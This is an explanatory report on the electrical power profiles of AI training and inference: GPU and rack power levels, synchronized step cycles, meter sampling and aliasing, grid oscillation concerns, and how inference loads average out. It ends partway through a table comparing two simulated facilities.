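# Power-draw profiles of AI training and inference: measuring them, smoothing them and identifying the workload from them

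## Background: how AI jobs use electricity and how the use is measured

A power trace, or load curve, is a record of the electrical power that a chip, a rack of computers or a whole data centre draws over time. In an ordinary data centre the curve is fairly smooth, because thousands of unrelated jobs raise and lower their power draw at different moments and the changes largely cancel out. When a data centre trains a large artificial intelligence (AI) model, thousands of chips work on one job, stop to exchange results and start again together, so the draw of the whole building can rise and fall about once a second. Answering users' requests with a finished model, called inference, produces a less regular curve.

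AI data centers are big enough that how they draw power matters outside the site. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of AI facilities from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at the largest site, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, has a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

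Grid engineers want to know whether the swings in power draw are safe. A load that rises and falls in a steady rhythm pushes on the grid at that frequency, and a grid oscillates easily at its natural frequencies. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* that slow swings can amplify existing oscillations between regions, while faster ones can strain the shafts of nearby generators. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, issued a formal alert on large loads in 2026. Recipients had until 3 August to answer its questions, according to *Large loads continue to reshape power grid planning and operations* (2026), a notice from MRO, a regional reliability body.

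Researchers in AI governance want to know whether the same power curve reveals what the computers are doing. An agreement to regulate large training runs would need an outside inspector who could tell when a cluster is training, even if its operator wanted to hide it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, argue for a meter on the supply cable because the inspector would not have to trust the operator's chips, software or staff. This use of the curve conflicts with the grid operator's interest in a steady load, because a battery large enough to flatten the load completely would also remove the pattern the inspector needs.

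### From the chip to the grid connection

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts (W). A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) a million and a gigawatt (GW) a billion. Energy is power added up over time. For example, a 40-watt bulb left on for five hours uses 200 watthours (U.S. Energy Information Administration, *Measuring electricity*). Two loads can use the same energy in an hour even if their power draw varies differently during that hour.

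Most of the power in an AI data centre goes to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. A GPU's idle power is what it draws when switched on with no work, and its thermal design power (TDP) is the sustained draw the manufacturer rates it for. NVIDIA's H100, an older chip with good public measurements, has a TDP of 700 W. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) tested H100s at a US national laboratory and recorded 72.5 W at idle and a mean peak of 696 W in a demanding mathematical benchmark, an almost tenfold difference.

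TDP limits only sustained draw. Data-centre GPUs stay within their TDP when measured over a full second but can exceed it for about 50 milliseconds, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. TDP ratings are also rising fast. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives 2.3 kW for the Rubin GPU, more than three times the H100's rating.

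A server holds several GPUs along with ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and network cards. Each server at the national laboratory has four H100 GPUs and two CPUs. Together these six chips should draw up to 3,520 W, including 2,800 W for the GPUs. At idle, the six chips drew only about 420 W. Most of a server's power draw therefore disappears when its GPUs pause.

Servers go into racks, which are tall cabinets with their own power supplies. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and draws between 190 and 230 kW. A facility consists of halls filled with racks. NVIDIA quotes about 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100 MW facility.

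Some electricity is lost at each stage between the grid connection and the chip. Mughees and colleagues put the losses at 2–3% in the facility's distribution equipment and 2–4% in the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the battery-backed unit that keeps equipment running through an outage. The rack's power supply loses another 4–6%, and the regulators beside the chip, which reduce the voltage to below one volt, lose 8–12%. Together, these losses leave 77–85% of the electricity for the chip, not counting what cooling uses.

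Published power figures for a site may cover its computing equipment alone ("IT power") or everything behind the grid connection. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the site's total energy use to that of its computing equipment over the same period. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. At 1.2, the New Carlisle campus would need about 1,240 MW from outside to run all its computers at full power. The campus may not use all of this capacity, and one site may divide its chips among many jobs and customers.

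What a meter records therefore depends on where it is. A sensor on a chip records only that chip's power draw. A meter at the grid connection records the total draw of every job in the building plus the cooling, and the UPS and any other energy storage along the way may smooth the swings before they reach it.

### What the chips do in training and in inference

A language model is a large set of numbers called parameters. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion of them. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps, also called iterations. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model and receives its own small share of the training data.

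A training step begins with the forward pass, in which each chip runs its data through the model to get predictions. In the backward pass, the chip compares the predictions with the right answers and works out in which direction and by how much to change each parameter to reduce the error. These proposed changes are the gradients. The chips then combine their gradients over the network in an operation called all-reduce, which adds or averages them and gives every chip the same result. Finally, in the update, each chip applies that result to its copy of the parameters, and the next step starts.

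The first two stages involve heavy arithmetic, and a GPU's draw during them can come close to its TDP. During the exchange, the arithmetic units do little work and the draw drops, sometimes nearly to idle. This alternation causes the swing, which repeats at the step frequency, the number of steps completed per second.

The cycle matters to the grid mainly because all the chips go through it together. They have to, since each step needs an average over all the chips, which cannot be computed until the last one has delivered its part. If 999 chips finish the backward pass in 0.8 seconds and one takes 0.9, the 999 wait for a tenth of a second and the step takes that much longer. Letting the fast chips go ahead would leave different chips with different versions of the model. Some methods tolerate this, but developers have mostly avoided them for fear of a less accurate result. Very large models,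 whose parameters do not fit on one chip, add more waiting points within the step, because chips holding neighbouring pieces of the model must pass intermediate results to each other.

Engineers call the slow chip a straggler, and stragglers are common. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance, each on at least 128 GPUs. They simulated how long each job would have taken if all its chips had kept pace, and found that stragglers had slowed 42.5% of the jobs by at least a tenth. Faulty machines were rarely the cause. More often, the software had divided the work unevenly or some chips had received longer texts than others.

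The delay from a straggler tends to persist. Lin and colleagues found that most steps within an affected job lost a similar amount of time, and in one test in *Efficient AllReduce with Stragglers* (2025) the same GPU came last in 98% of iterations. A straggler of this sort slows the whole job, but the job's steps still appear on the load curve at regular intervals.

Training also has rarer interruptions to save checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's current state, saved at intervals so that a failure does not erase days of work. Chips may pause during a save, and their power draw may fall.

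During inference, the model takes in a prompt and produces an answer without computing gradients or updating its weights. It produces the answer in tokens, fragments of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. In the prefill stage, the chips process the whole prompt at once in a short burst of heavy arithmetic. In the decode stage, they generate the answer one token at a time, at lower power. A server handles many requests together, and requests constantly join and leave the group, so the work changes from moment to moment and with the number of people using the service.

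### What a meter records

A meter's sampling rate is how often it takes a reading, and its averaging interval is the span of time each reading covers. Together they determine whether a swing in power shows up in the readings.

Suppose a facility's power draw alternates all day between 100 MW for half a second and 70 MW for half a second. The pattern repeats once a second, so its frequency is one hertz (1 Hz). A meter taking 20 near-instantaneous readings a second records ten at 100 MW, then ten at 70 MW, and a plot of the readings looks like a square wave. Engineers also care how quickly the power changes, which is called the ramp rate. If the rise from 70 to 100 MW takes a tenth of a second, the ramp rate is 300 MW per second.

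Utilities charge large customers partly on their highest short-term demand. *Demand Charges* (LeBel, Weston and Sandoval, 2020) gives 15, 30 or 60 minutes as the typical measuring period. Over 15 minutes, a billing meter on the same cable would average 900 complete cycles and record 85 MW. On the bill, this facility would be identical to one that draws a steady 85 MW. *Understanding Large Commercial Electric Bills* (Colorado Springs Utilities, 2021) describes a related case, in which the surge from starting a large motor lasts a few seconds and hardly affects the demand charge.

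Between these extremes lie the instruments that grid operators use, whose reporting rates Chatterjee and colleagues describe.

| Instrument | Usual output | Record of the 100/70 MW load |
|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | One average per 15, 30 or 60 minutes | Flat line at 85 MW |
| Control-room telemetry (SCADA) | One reading every 1–5 seconds | Flat line, or a false slow wave |
| Phasor measurement unit (PMU) | 30, 60 or 120 reports a second | The swing, with rounded edges |
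| Waveform recorder | Thousands of voltage and current samples a second | The swing and any faster ripple |

A false slow wave is worse than a flat line. If the facility's power swings slow slightly to 0.9 cycles a second and a meter takes one instantaneous reading every second, each reading catches the cycle a little earlier than the one before. The readings then trace a gentle swing that repeats every ten seconds but does not exist in the actual power draw. This effect is called aliasing, and the remedy is to take more than two readings per cycle of the fastest swing of interest.

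In October 2024 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, examined an oscillation at a large cryptocurrency-mining site. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) reporting 30 times a second recorded a 25 MW swing at about 7.5 Hz, but a faster recorder at the same spot showed that the swing was actually 50 MW at about 23 Hz. Aliasing had made the frequency appear lower, and filtering inside the PMU had helped to halve the measured size.

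The H100 chip has a built-in power sensor, which Vercellino and colleagues logged every 0.1 seconds. Its readings have an error of about ±5%, according to NVIDIA's documentation. Ten readings a second are enough to measure a one-second cycle but too few to measure a 50-millisecond overshoot.

A trace shows power against time. Breaking the same record down by frequency gives a power spectrum, which shows how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. "Power" here is a signal-processing term for the square of a swing's size, whatever the quantity, so a temperature record has a power spectrum too. The 100/70 MW load is an average of 85 MW plus a set of smooth waves: one at 1 Hz that reaches 19.1 MW above and below the average, one at 3 Hz a third as high, one at 5 Hz a fifth as high, and so on. The waves above 1 Hz produce the sharp corners where the load jumps between its two levels. In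 the spectrum, about 81% of the variation is in a spike at 1 Hz and 9% is in a smaller one at 3 Hz.

A load that varies just as much but at random has no such spike in its spectrum, only a low, broad spread. The two loads may be hard to tell apart by eye in a plot of power against time, especially with other equipment on the same cable, but they are easy to tell apart in the spectrum. Real training steps differ a little in length, so the spike is wider than it would be if the steps were identical, and it may drift as the job speeds up or slows down. Longer recordings can distinguish frequencies that are closer together. Five minutes of readings can distinguish frequencies about 0.003 Hz apart, whereas ten seconds can barely tell 0.9 Hz from 1 Hz.

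## Working out the power trace of a synchronized training run

An engineer who knows a few facts about a training job can sketch its load curve before the job starts. Most of the curve's shape depends on four numbers: the step frequency, the share of each step that the chips spend computing, the drop in power while they exchange gradients, and the variation between steps.

### The two-phase model

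In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) built a model from these numbers to simulate the effect of AI data centres on a grid. They divided each step into a high-power computing phase and a low-power communication phase, and assumed that the draw jumps instantly between the two.

If f₀ is the job's step frequency, step number i lasts

T = 1 / [f₀ × (1 + ξ)]

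where ξ is a random number, drawn afresh for every step from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. In a job that averages one step a second, about two-thirds of the steps therefore last between 0.91 and 1.11 seconds. A share r of each step is at high power and the rest at low power. The two levels are

high phase: P × (1 + Δ_high + η_high)

low phase: P × (1 − Δ_low + η_low)

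P is the nominal power while the chips compute. The Δ terms shift the level of a whole phase. Δ_high averages zero and Δ_low averages 0.3, and each varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.05. The η terms are a fast ripple within each phase, with a standard deviation of 2–5% of P when the chips compute and 1–3% when they communicate.

| Quantity | Value | Where Ko and Zhu got it |
|---|---|---|
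| Step frequency | 0.5–1.5 Hz, fixed for each job | Grid-monitoring reports that linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz |
| Share of step at high power | 55–80% | GPU profiling studies |
| Drop during communication | 30% on average | Earlier published measurements |
| Variation in step length | 10% | Measured variation in how heavily jobs use their GPUs |

Nobody has fitted these values to meter readings from a real facility, and Ko and Zhu had no access to such data. They compared their curves by eye with a trace published by Google and with measurements on GPUs. Researchers from Amazon's cloud division and Meta reviewed the results and found them realistic. These checks are decent support for the shape of the curve but weaker support for the numbers. The frequency range came from oscillations that grid monitors had already detected, so a simulation using it is not independent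 evidence that AI jobs cycle near 1 Hz.

The 10% variation is probably the least reliable value, because it describes how heavily jobs use their chips, not how long steps take. Timing errors accumulate, so after 25 steps a job with this much variation is typically half a step ahead of or behind a perfect clock, which broadens the spike in its power spectrum. Lin and colleagues found that a straggler delays most steps of a job by a similar amount, which suggests that real jobs may be steadier than this. Kimpson and colleagues, who reuse Ko and Zhu's equations, also let the step frequency wander slowly over the length of a recording.

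### Estimating the step frequency

The step frequency can be estimated from the size of the job. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations for every token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass needs about twice as many, because each layer must work out gradients for both its inputs and its weights. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

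step time ≈ (6 × parameters × tokens per batch) / (number of chips × operations per second per chip) + communication time that does not overlap with computing

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has figures for trying this on a real job. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model with batches of 4 million tokens at first, then 8 million, then 16 million. *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on checkpointing, puts the number of GPUs at about 16,000. Each is an H100, which can do at most 989 trillion operations a second at the usual precision. Assuming the chips reach 40% of that, steps at the three batch sizes take about 1.5, 3.1 and 6.1 seconds, not counting communication time. The step frequency therefore falls from 0.65 Hz to 0.16 Hz during the job, starting inside Ko and Zhu's range and ending far below it.

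Other sources also describe steps longer than a second. *PHOENIX* (2026), which describes a failure-recovery system, uses a run on 64 servers with steps of 2.08 seconds, or 0.48 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) takes 1 to 10 seconds as the range of interest for large grids. Ko and Zhu's model also works at these frequencies, but anyone looking for training in a load curve should search well below 0.5 Hz.

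Adding chips has the opposite effect to enlarging the batch. Suppose each training step takes 0.8 seconds of computation and 0.2 seconds of communication. With twice as many chips and the same batch, computation takes 0.4 seconds. If communication still takes 0.2 seconds, the frequency of the power swings rises from 1 Hz to 1.67 Hz, and the share of each step spent at high power falls from 80% to 67%.

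In many jobs, power also follows a faster cycle within each step. When a batch is too large to fit in the chips' memory, the software splits it into micro-batches and runs a forward and a backward pass on each before updating the model. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded this pattern in 1,788 fine-tuning runs, which trained finished models further on small sets of examples. Most runs used four GPUs, and the researchers measured each GPU's power every 0.1 seconds. The forward pass appeared as a short burst of high power and the backward pass as a longer, more variable stretch. The spectrum of such a trace can have spikes at both the step frequency and the micro-batch frequency, and it is easy to mistake the micro-batch spike for the step spike.

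### A worked example: 100,000 chips

Suppose 100,000 chips each draw 1 kW while computing, and each step lasts one second, 70% of it at high power. Together the chips draw 100 MW for 0.7 seconds and then, with Ko and Zhu's 30% drop, 70 MW for 0.3 seconds. The swing is 30 MW and the average draw is 91 MW.

If the chips instead fall almost to idle, which is about a tenth of TDP for an H100, the low level becomes 10 MW, the swing 90 MW and the average 73 MW. This second job uses a fifth less energy than the first, and its swing is three times as large.

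Published figures for the low phase cover nearly the whole range between these cases. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) uses a profile based on a real trace that alternates between 50% and 100% of rated load. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes an 80% fall for an H100. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) cites measurements, taken 50 times a second, of eight-H100 servers training a small Llama model. The servers drew 82.5% of their TDP while computing and 24.9% in the dips. Scaled to 100 MW of rated chips, the cases compare as follows.

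| Basis | High level | Low level | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and Zhu | 100 MW | 70 MW | 30 MW |
| Krajacic and colleagues | 100 MW | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| Eight-GPU servers | 82.5 MW | 25 MW | 58 MW |
| Jensen and colleagues | 100 MW | 20 MW | 80 MW |
| Fall to idle | 100 MW | 10 MW | 90 MW |

The size of the swing is only part of what a grid engineer needs. The other part is how much of it falls at the step frequency, and that depends on how long the dip lasts. For a load that jumps between two levels, Krajacic and colleagues give the standard formula. With S for the swing and r for the share of time at high power, the smooth wave at h times the step frequency rises above and falls below the average by

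A = (2S / hπ) × |sin(hπr)|

This gives a 1 Hz wave of 15.5 MW for the 30 MW swing and 46 MW for the 90 MW swing. The eight-GPU servers spent only 12% of their time in the low state. If a 100 MW cluster had one such dip per step, the wave at 1 Hz would be 13.5 MW, slightly smaller than with Ko and Zhu's much shallower drop. The waves at 2 and 3 Hz would be nearly as large, at 12.6 and 11.1 MW, because a short dip spreads its variation over many frequencies, while a longer one concentrates it at the step frequency.

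These figures are for the chips alone. Electrical losses make the swing larger at the grid connection. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* allows for a 10% loss and calculates a swing of 66.7 MW for 100,000 H100s that each fall from 700 W to 100 W. Equipment that draws steadily, such as cooling and storage, raises the site's total power without changing the swing in megawatts, so the swing is a smaller percentage of the total.

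### Why synchronized swings add up

The same 100,000 chips would hardly disturb the grid if they ran independently of one another. Let s be the standard deviation of one chip's power draw, a measure of how far the draw typically is from its average. A chip that draws 1,000 W for 70% of the time and 700 W for the rest has an s of about 137 W.

When the power draw of N chips rises and falls together, their departures from the average add up, and the total has a standard deviation of N × s, or 13.7 MW for 100,000 chips. When the chips vary independently, some draw more than average while others draw less, so the departures partly cancel. Their variances (s² each) add up to N × s², which gives the total a standard deviation of √N × s, or 43 kW. Synchronization therefore makes the fluctuation of 100,000 chips 316 times larger. Doubling the number of chips doubles the fluctuation if they are synchronized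 but raises it by only 41% if they are independent.

Real facilities lie between these extremes. If the correlation between every pair of chips is ρ, the variance of the total is s² × [N + N(N − 1)ρ], so a correlation of just 0.01 raises the fluctuation from 43 kW to about 1.4 MW. The fluctuation also depends on the number of separate jobs. If ten equal jobs share the 100,000 chips and run independently, the total fluctuates by 13.7 MW divided by √10, or 4.3 MW. Ko and Zhu assume that one large training job takes 90% of a facility's AI load and that smaller training and fine-tuning jobs take the rest. They call this split an educated estimate, based on discussions with data-centre developers and on the growth of language models.

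*AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) reproduces a Google chart in which the load fluctuates by about 1.5 MW at a cloud data centre and 15 MW at an AI data centre. This ratio of about 10 to 1 is much smaller than 316 to 1. Cloud jobs are not fully independent, since their users keep similar hours and one job may occupy many machines, and an AI facility may run several jobs at once.

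Wang and colleagues define a test of whether the power swings of a server's GPUs add up. They take the 99th percentile of the rate of change in the server's total power and divide it by the sum of the same percentile for each GPU. A ratio near one means that the GPUs ramp together, and a lower ratio means that their ramps partly cancel.

### What developers have documented

Meta described the problem publicly early on, in its Llama 3 report. Tens of thousands of GPUs could raise or lower their power draw at the same time, causing fluctuations across the data centre "on the order of tens of megawatts". The causes Meta listed included waiting for a checkpoint, waiting for communication to finish, and the start or end of the whole job.

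The report does not give the size of the swing from each cause. Sixteen thousand H100s at 700 W draw about 11 MW, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the computing capacity of the whole 24,000-GPU cluster at 30 MW. A swing of 20 MW would be two-thirds of that capacity, which fits a start-up or shutdown better than an ordinary exchange of gradients.

In 2025, Choukse and colleagues published a power trace from a large production job on racks of H100 servers, together with its spectrum. The GPUs' draw swung between nearly TDP and nearly idle. The time between drops ranged from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Most of the energy in the spectrum lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

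That band should not be read as a range of step frequencies, because some of the energy near 3 Hz may come from the faster waves that give a slower swing its sharp edges. Jensen and colleagues later used a version of the same trace to test their equipment and found that its largest dips came about 22 seconds apart, which put a prominent peak near 0.045 Hz, below the published band. Neither paper explains the 22-second pattern. It could come from a very large batch made up of many micro-batches or from a regular pause every few steps. A ten-second recording of this job could miss the largest dips.

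*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) extends the measurements to newer chips and a larger site, a 150 MW Meta data centre with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. Meta limits each GPU to 1,020 W, so together they can draw about 85 MW, close to the total in the 100,000-chip example. When one training job occupies most of the cluster, the power swings reach the scale of the whole data centre. The engineers published a trace of the site's power in which software removes the training pulses by filling the gaps with dummy work.

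The power swing is proportionally smaller for a whole rack than for its GPUs. In their power budget, GPUs account for about 70% of the power planned for a rack, so if the GPUs' draw fell by 90% and everything else stayed constant, the rack's draw would fall by 63%.

Even the operator of such a site may not have a usable trace. Meta's rack power supplies average their readings over one second, and the monitoring system stores a value only every few seconds, so the stored record is too coarse to show a one-second cycle. The readings were also consistently too high when the engineers checked them against an oscilloscope.

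On a smaller scale, Wang and colleagues compared four types of GPU. The H100 and H200 drew more power than the older A100 and L40S, and their steps were shorter and more regular, with steeper power ramps. If that trend continues, the same job's power draw will cycle faster and more abruptly on each new generation of chips, unless developers increase the batch size to compensate.

### Slower events

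**Start-up.** A large job starts well below full power. Its chips first set up the groups in which they will communicate, which can take up to 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs, according to *FFTrainer* (2025). Loading data and the saved model takes minutes more. In Wang and colleagues' traces, start-up appears as two flat stretches of low power. The load jumps when the first training step begins. In the 100,000-chip example, it would rise from between 10 and 20 MW to 100 MW, possibly in less than a second. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) compares such jumps with the severe disturbances that grid operators plan for.

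**Checkpointing.** Wang and colleagues saw computing largely stop during a save and power fall to a plateau near the draw of a GPU that is active but has no work. That is higher than true idle. In their inference tests, H100s with a model loaded drew a median of 126 W (18% of TDP) while waiting for the first request. A checkpoint in the 100,000-chip example might therefore take the load from 100 MW to about 18 MW. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) also describes a short, deep drop followed by a steep recovery.

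Reports differ on how long the drop lasts. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say a few milliseconds, but the run in *PHOENIX* needed 8.9 seconds for each checkpoint. Both may be right for different software, because chips can resume almost at once if they copy their state into nearby memory and let other equipment write it to disk, instead of waiting for the disk themselves. *PHOENIX* has a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, or about every 2.9 hours, and *Checkmate* uses an interval of 30 minutes for its Llama 3 calculation. Because checkpoints are so far apart, they appear on a load curve as isolated notches that are easy to tell from the regular cycle of steps.

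**Evaluation.** Developers sometimes pause training to test the model on text it has not seen. The chips then run only forward passes and exchange no gradients, so the step rhythm should stop while the average draw stays fairly high. Few published figures show how long these pauses last, but a rough estimate is possible. A forward pass takes about a third of the computing in a training step. In the one-second example, testing on as much text as 100 training batches would take roughly 25 seconds.

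**Failure and restart.** When one chip fails, the whole job stops. The software must detect the fault, replace the faulty machine, rebuild the communication groups and reload the last checkpoint. In *PHOENIX*, a conventional restart took 150 seconds on 64 servers, and the paper's faster method took about 30. The start-up times in *FFTrainer* imply that a restart on thousands of GPUs can take more than 15 minutes. Most chips have nothing to compute during this time, so the load may stay near its idle level until training resumes.

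The job must then repeat the work it did after the last checkpoint. *Checkmate* puts the average loss for Llama 3 at 4,096 GPU-hours per failure with checkpoints every 30 minutes, or 15 minutes of the whole cluster's work. The chips repeat this work at full power, so a load curve shows the restart but not the lost progress.

Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports an average of 56.2 hours between failures on a 504-GPU training cluster. At the same rate per chip, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 17 minutes. Large operators presumably do better, but Jensen and colleagues say that checkpoints, restarts, faults and stalls together interrupt large jobs every few minutes.

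**End of the job.** When training finishes, the load falls to idle, a drop of about 90 MW in the example, and stays there until another job takes over the chips. An operator knows roughly when a planned run will end and can release the chips in stages, which is not possible when a job crashes.

### Overlap, slow chips and several sites

The gap between a 30% drop and a fall almost to idle is probably due mainly to differences in how much communication overlaps with computation. The backward pass works through the model from its last layer to its first, so software can start combining the gradients of the last layers while the chips are still computing those of the earlier ones. The chips wait only for the communication left over at the end, which engineers call exposed communication. Better overlap makes the dip shorter and may make it shallower. Choukse and colleagues say that most jobs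 still have a significant wait at the end of each step.

Slow sensors can also make a deep dip look shallow. If a chip's power falls by 90% for 0.1 seconds and the sensor averages over 0.3 seconds, the lowest reading is only 30% below the high level. A reported drop is therefore hard to interpret without the sensor's averaging interval.

A slow chip changes both the frequency and the average of the job's power trace. When Ardestani and colleagues lowered the power limit of one server in a training job, the other servers drew less power too, because their chips spent more time waiting. Heat has a similar effect. Meta found that the speed of Llama 3 training varied by 1–2% over the day because higher midday temperatures affected the GPUs' clock speeds. For a job whose power rises and falls once per second (1 Hz), that moves the spike in the frequency spectrum by 0.01 to 0.02 Hz, enough to see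 in a five-minute recording.

Small timing differences between racks have little effect on the main power swing. Ardestani and colleagues found that power peaks in different racks were milliseconds apart even in synchronized training. If the offsets have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, they reduce a 1 Hz wave in the site's total power by only 0.2%, but they more than halve a 20 Hz ripple. The site's total is therefore smoother than one chip's trace but keeps almost all of the swing from the step cycle.

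Spreading a job over several sites does not remove the periodic swings in power draw either. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) points out that every campus working on the same job has the same step cycle in its load. If two equal sites run 50 milliseconds apart, the amplitude of their combined 1 Hz swing is still almost 99% of the sum of their separate amplitudes, while a delay of half a second would cancel the swing.

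If two sites run separate jobs, one completing 1 step a second and the other 0.95, their power swings drift in and out of alignment every 20 seconds. The combined load swings widely, settles, then swings widely again, although neither job has changed.

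## Working out the power trace of inference, and comparing it with training

The load curve of a training job follows from a cycle that its software repeats for weeks. An inference server's draw depends instead on how many requests are in progress and which stage each has reached, so an engineer has to work out its load curve from the traffic.

### From a request to a power level

Suppose eight H100 GPUs serve a model with 70 billion parameters, and a user sends a prompt of 2,000 tokens. Prefill needs about two operations per parameter per token, like the forward pass in training. At 40% of the chips' maximum speed, prefill takes about 0.09 seconds. If the server then generates a 500-token answer at 50 tokens a second, decode takes ten seconds, more than a hundred times as long as prefill.

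Prefill draws more power than decode because each parameter the chips fetch from memory is used for all 2,000 tokens, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. In decode, the chips fetch the parameters again for every new token, along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far. The arithmetic units spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts prefill at 80–90% of TDP and decode at 40–60%.

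When a GPU serves many requests together, it can fetch the parameters once to produce the next token for all of them. In tests by Wang and colleagues, going from one request at a time to 256 cut the energy per output token by a factor of 17 to 72. It also raised the power draw until the GPU reached its limit. Beyond that point, extra requests made users wait longer but hardly changed the draw.

In continuous batching, requests constantly join and leave the batch, so some are in prefill while others are in decode, and the power draw passes through many levels between those of the two phases. Wilkins and colleagues found 8 to 12 recurring levels for each combination of model and hardware. At light load, their traces clearly show power jumping when a request arrives, holding steady during decode and stepping down when the answer is complete.

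### Random arrivals and why they average out

The average number of requests in progress equals the arrival rate times the time each request takes. If two requests arrive every second and each takes ten seconds, the server has 20 in progress on average. With completely random arrivals, the standard deviation of that number is the square root of 20, or about 4.5, which is 22% of the average. This variation has no fixed period, and most of it is slow because the number cannot change much faster than requests come and go. Bursts of prefill add faster spikes, which are just as irregular.

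A thousand such servers have an average of 20,000 requests in progress, with a standard deviation of 141, or 0.7%. Their fluctuations average out because the servers don't wait for one another. But when several GPUs in a server share one copy of a model, they ramp together and their ramps add up, so the independent unit is the copy of the model rather than the GPU.

Of the factors Wang and colleagues varied, traffic had the largest effect on a single server's power curve. When requests were sparse or bursty, GPUs fell idle between them. The usual spread in power grew from about 20 W to 1,100 W, and the steepest ramps grew about twentyfold.

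Wilkins and colleagues estimated how much power draw varies across a whole site by simulating 240 servers for a day, using published request traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The standard deviation fell from 58% of average power for one server to 13% for the site. If the servers had been fully independent, it would have fallen to about 4%. The difference corresponds to an average correlation between servers of roughly 0.04, most of which probably comes from the daily cycle they share. The simulation somewhat understates the site's variation, because it shifted each server's traffic by a different random amount of time, and real bursts are more likely to coincide.

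Grid planners have long relied on the same effect, which they call load diversity. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the example of air conditioning. A heatwave raises demand across a whole city, but the compressors still switch on and off at different seconds. Similarly, chatbot users are active at similar hours but send their prompts at different moments, so the power draw of inference can have a large daily cycle and still be smooth from one second to the next.

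### Training and inference on the same machines

Vercellino and colleagues measured the power draw of both training and inference on the national laboratory's H100 servers, each rated at 3.52 kW for its GPUs and CPUs together.

One test fine-tuned the language model Llama-2 70B on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers. After about three minutes of loading, the power began to swing as it usually does in synchronized training, and the swings were more pronounced on more servers. Average power rose linearly with the number of servers. So did the standard deviation, as expected when the servers' power rises and falls together. But part of the variation comes from loading and pauses, which also affect all the servers at once.

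The extra servers did not save energy. Sixteen servers finished the job in 30 minutes and two took 86, so eight times the hardware made it only 2.9 times faster. Each GPU processed the same small batch size, so the combined batch grew with the number of servers, and the model needed more passes through the data to reach the target quality.

A second test trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator with about 865 million parameters. On 16 servers, the draw swung between about 12 and 48 kW, or 21% and 85% of the rating. The largest swings came during evaluation, which is a form of inference. The machines generate pictures, making many passes to turn noise into each image, and synchronize from time to time as they do so.

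For inference, the researchers ran Llama-3 70B on a single server. In offline mode, the server received all its prompts at once. Power rose almost immediately, then stayed level or declined until the job ended 10 to 85 seconds later. Doubling the maximum answer length roughly doubled the running time. Power increased with the number of prompts up to about 325, where it levelled off at 2.8 kW.

In online mode, prompts arrived one after another, as they would from users. Power draw differed more between 10 and 20 prompts a second than between 100 and 1,000, because the server was already saturated at the higher rates. With a steady stream lasting three minutes, average power levelled off near 2.8 kW at 25 prompts a second, with sudden drops. Coding and conversation prompts gave similar curves.

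These results show that the usual figure of 40–60% of TDP for decode does not always hold. If the two CPUs drew only their idle power, each GPU in a server drawing 2.8 kW used about 670 W, or 95% of TDP. The CPUs probably drew more than that, which would put the GPUs somewhat lower, but still far above 60%. Low decode power is a sign that a server is lightly or moderately loaded, and a saturated server can draw nearly as much as one in the computing phase of training.

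### Two simulated facilities

Vercellino and colleagues then used the measurements to simulate two sites for a year in one-minute steps. The first was a 10 MW site with about 2,840 servers running a mix of the fine-tuning and image-training jobs, with submission times taken from Shanghai AI Laboratory job records. The second was a 1 MW site with 284 servers answering coding and conversation prompts, with traffic patterns from Azure. Utilization here means the share of servers in use, regardless of how much power they draw.

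| Average utilization | Training site: average and peak | Peak ÷ average | Inference site: average and peak | Peak ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
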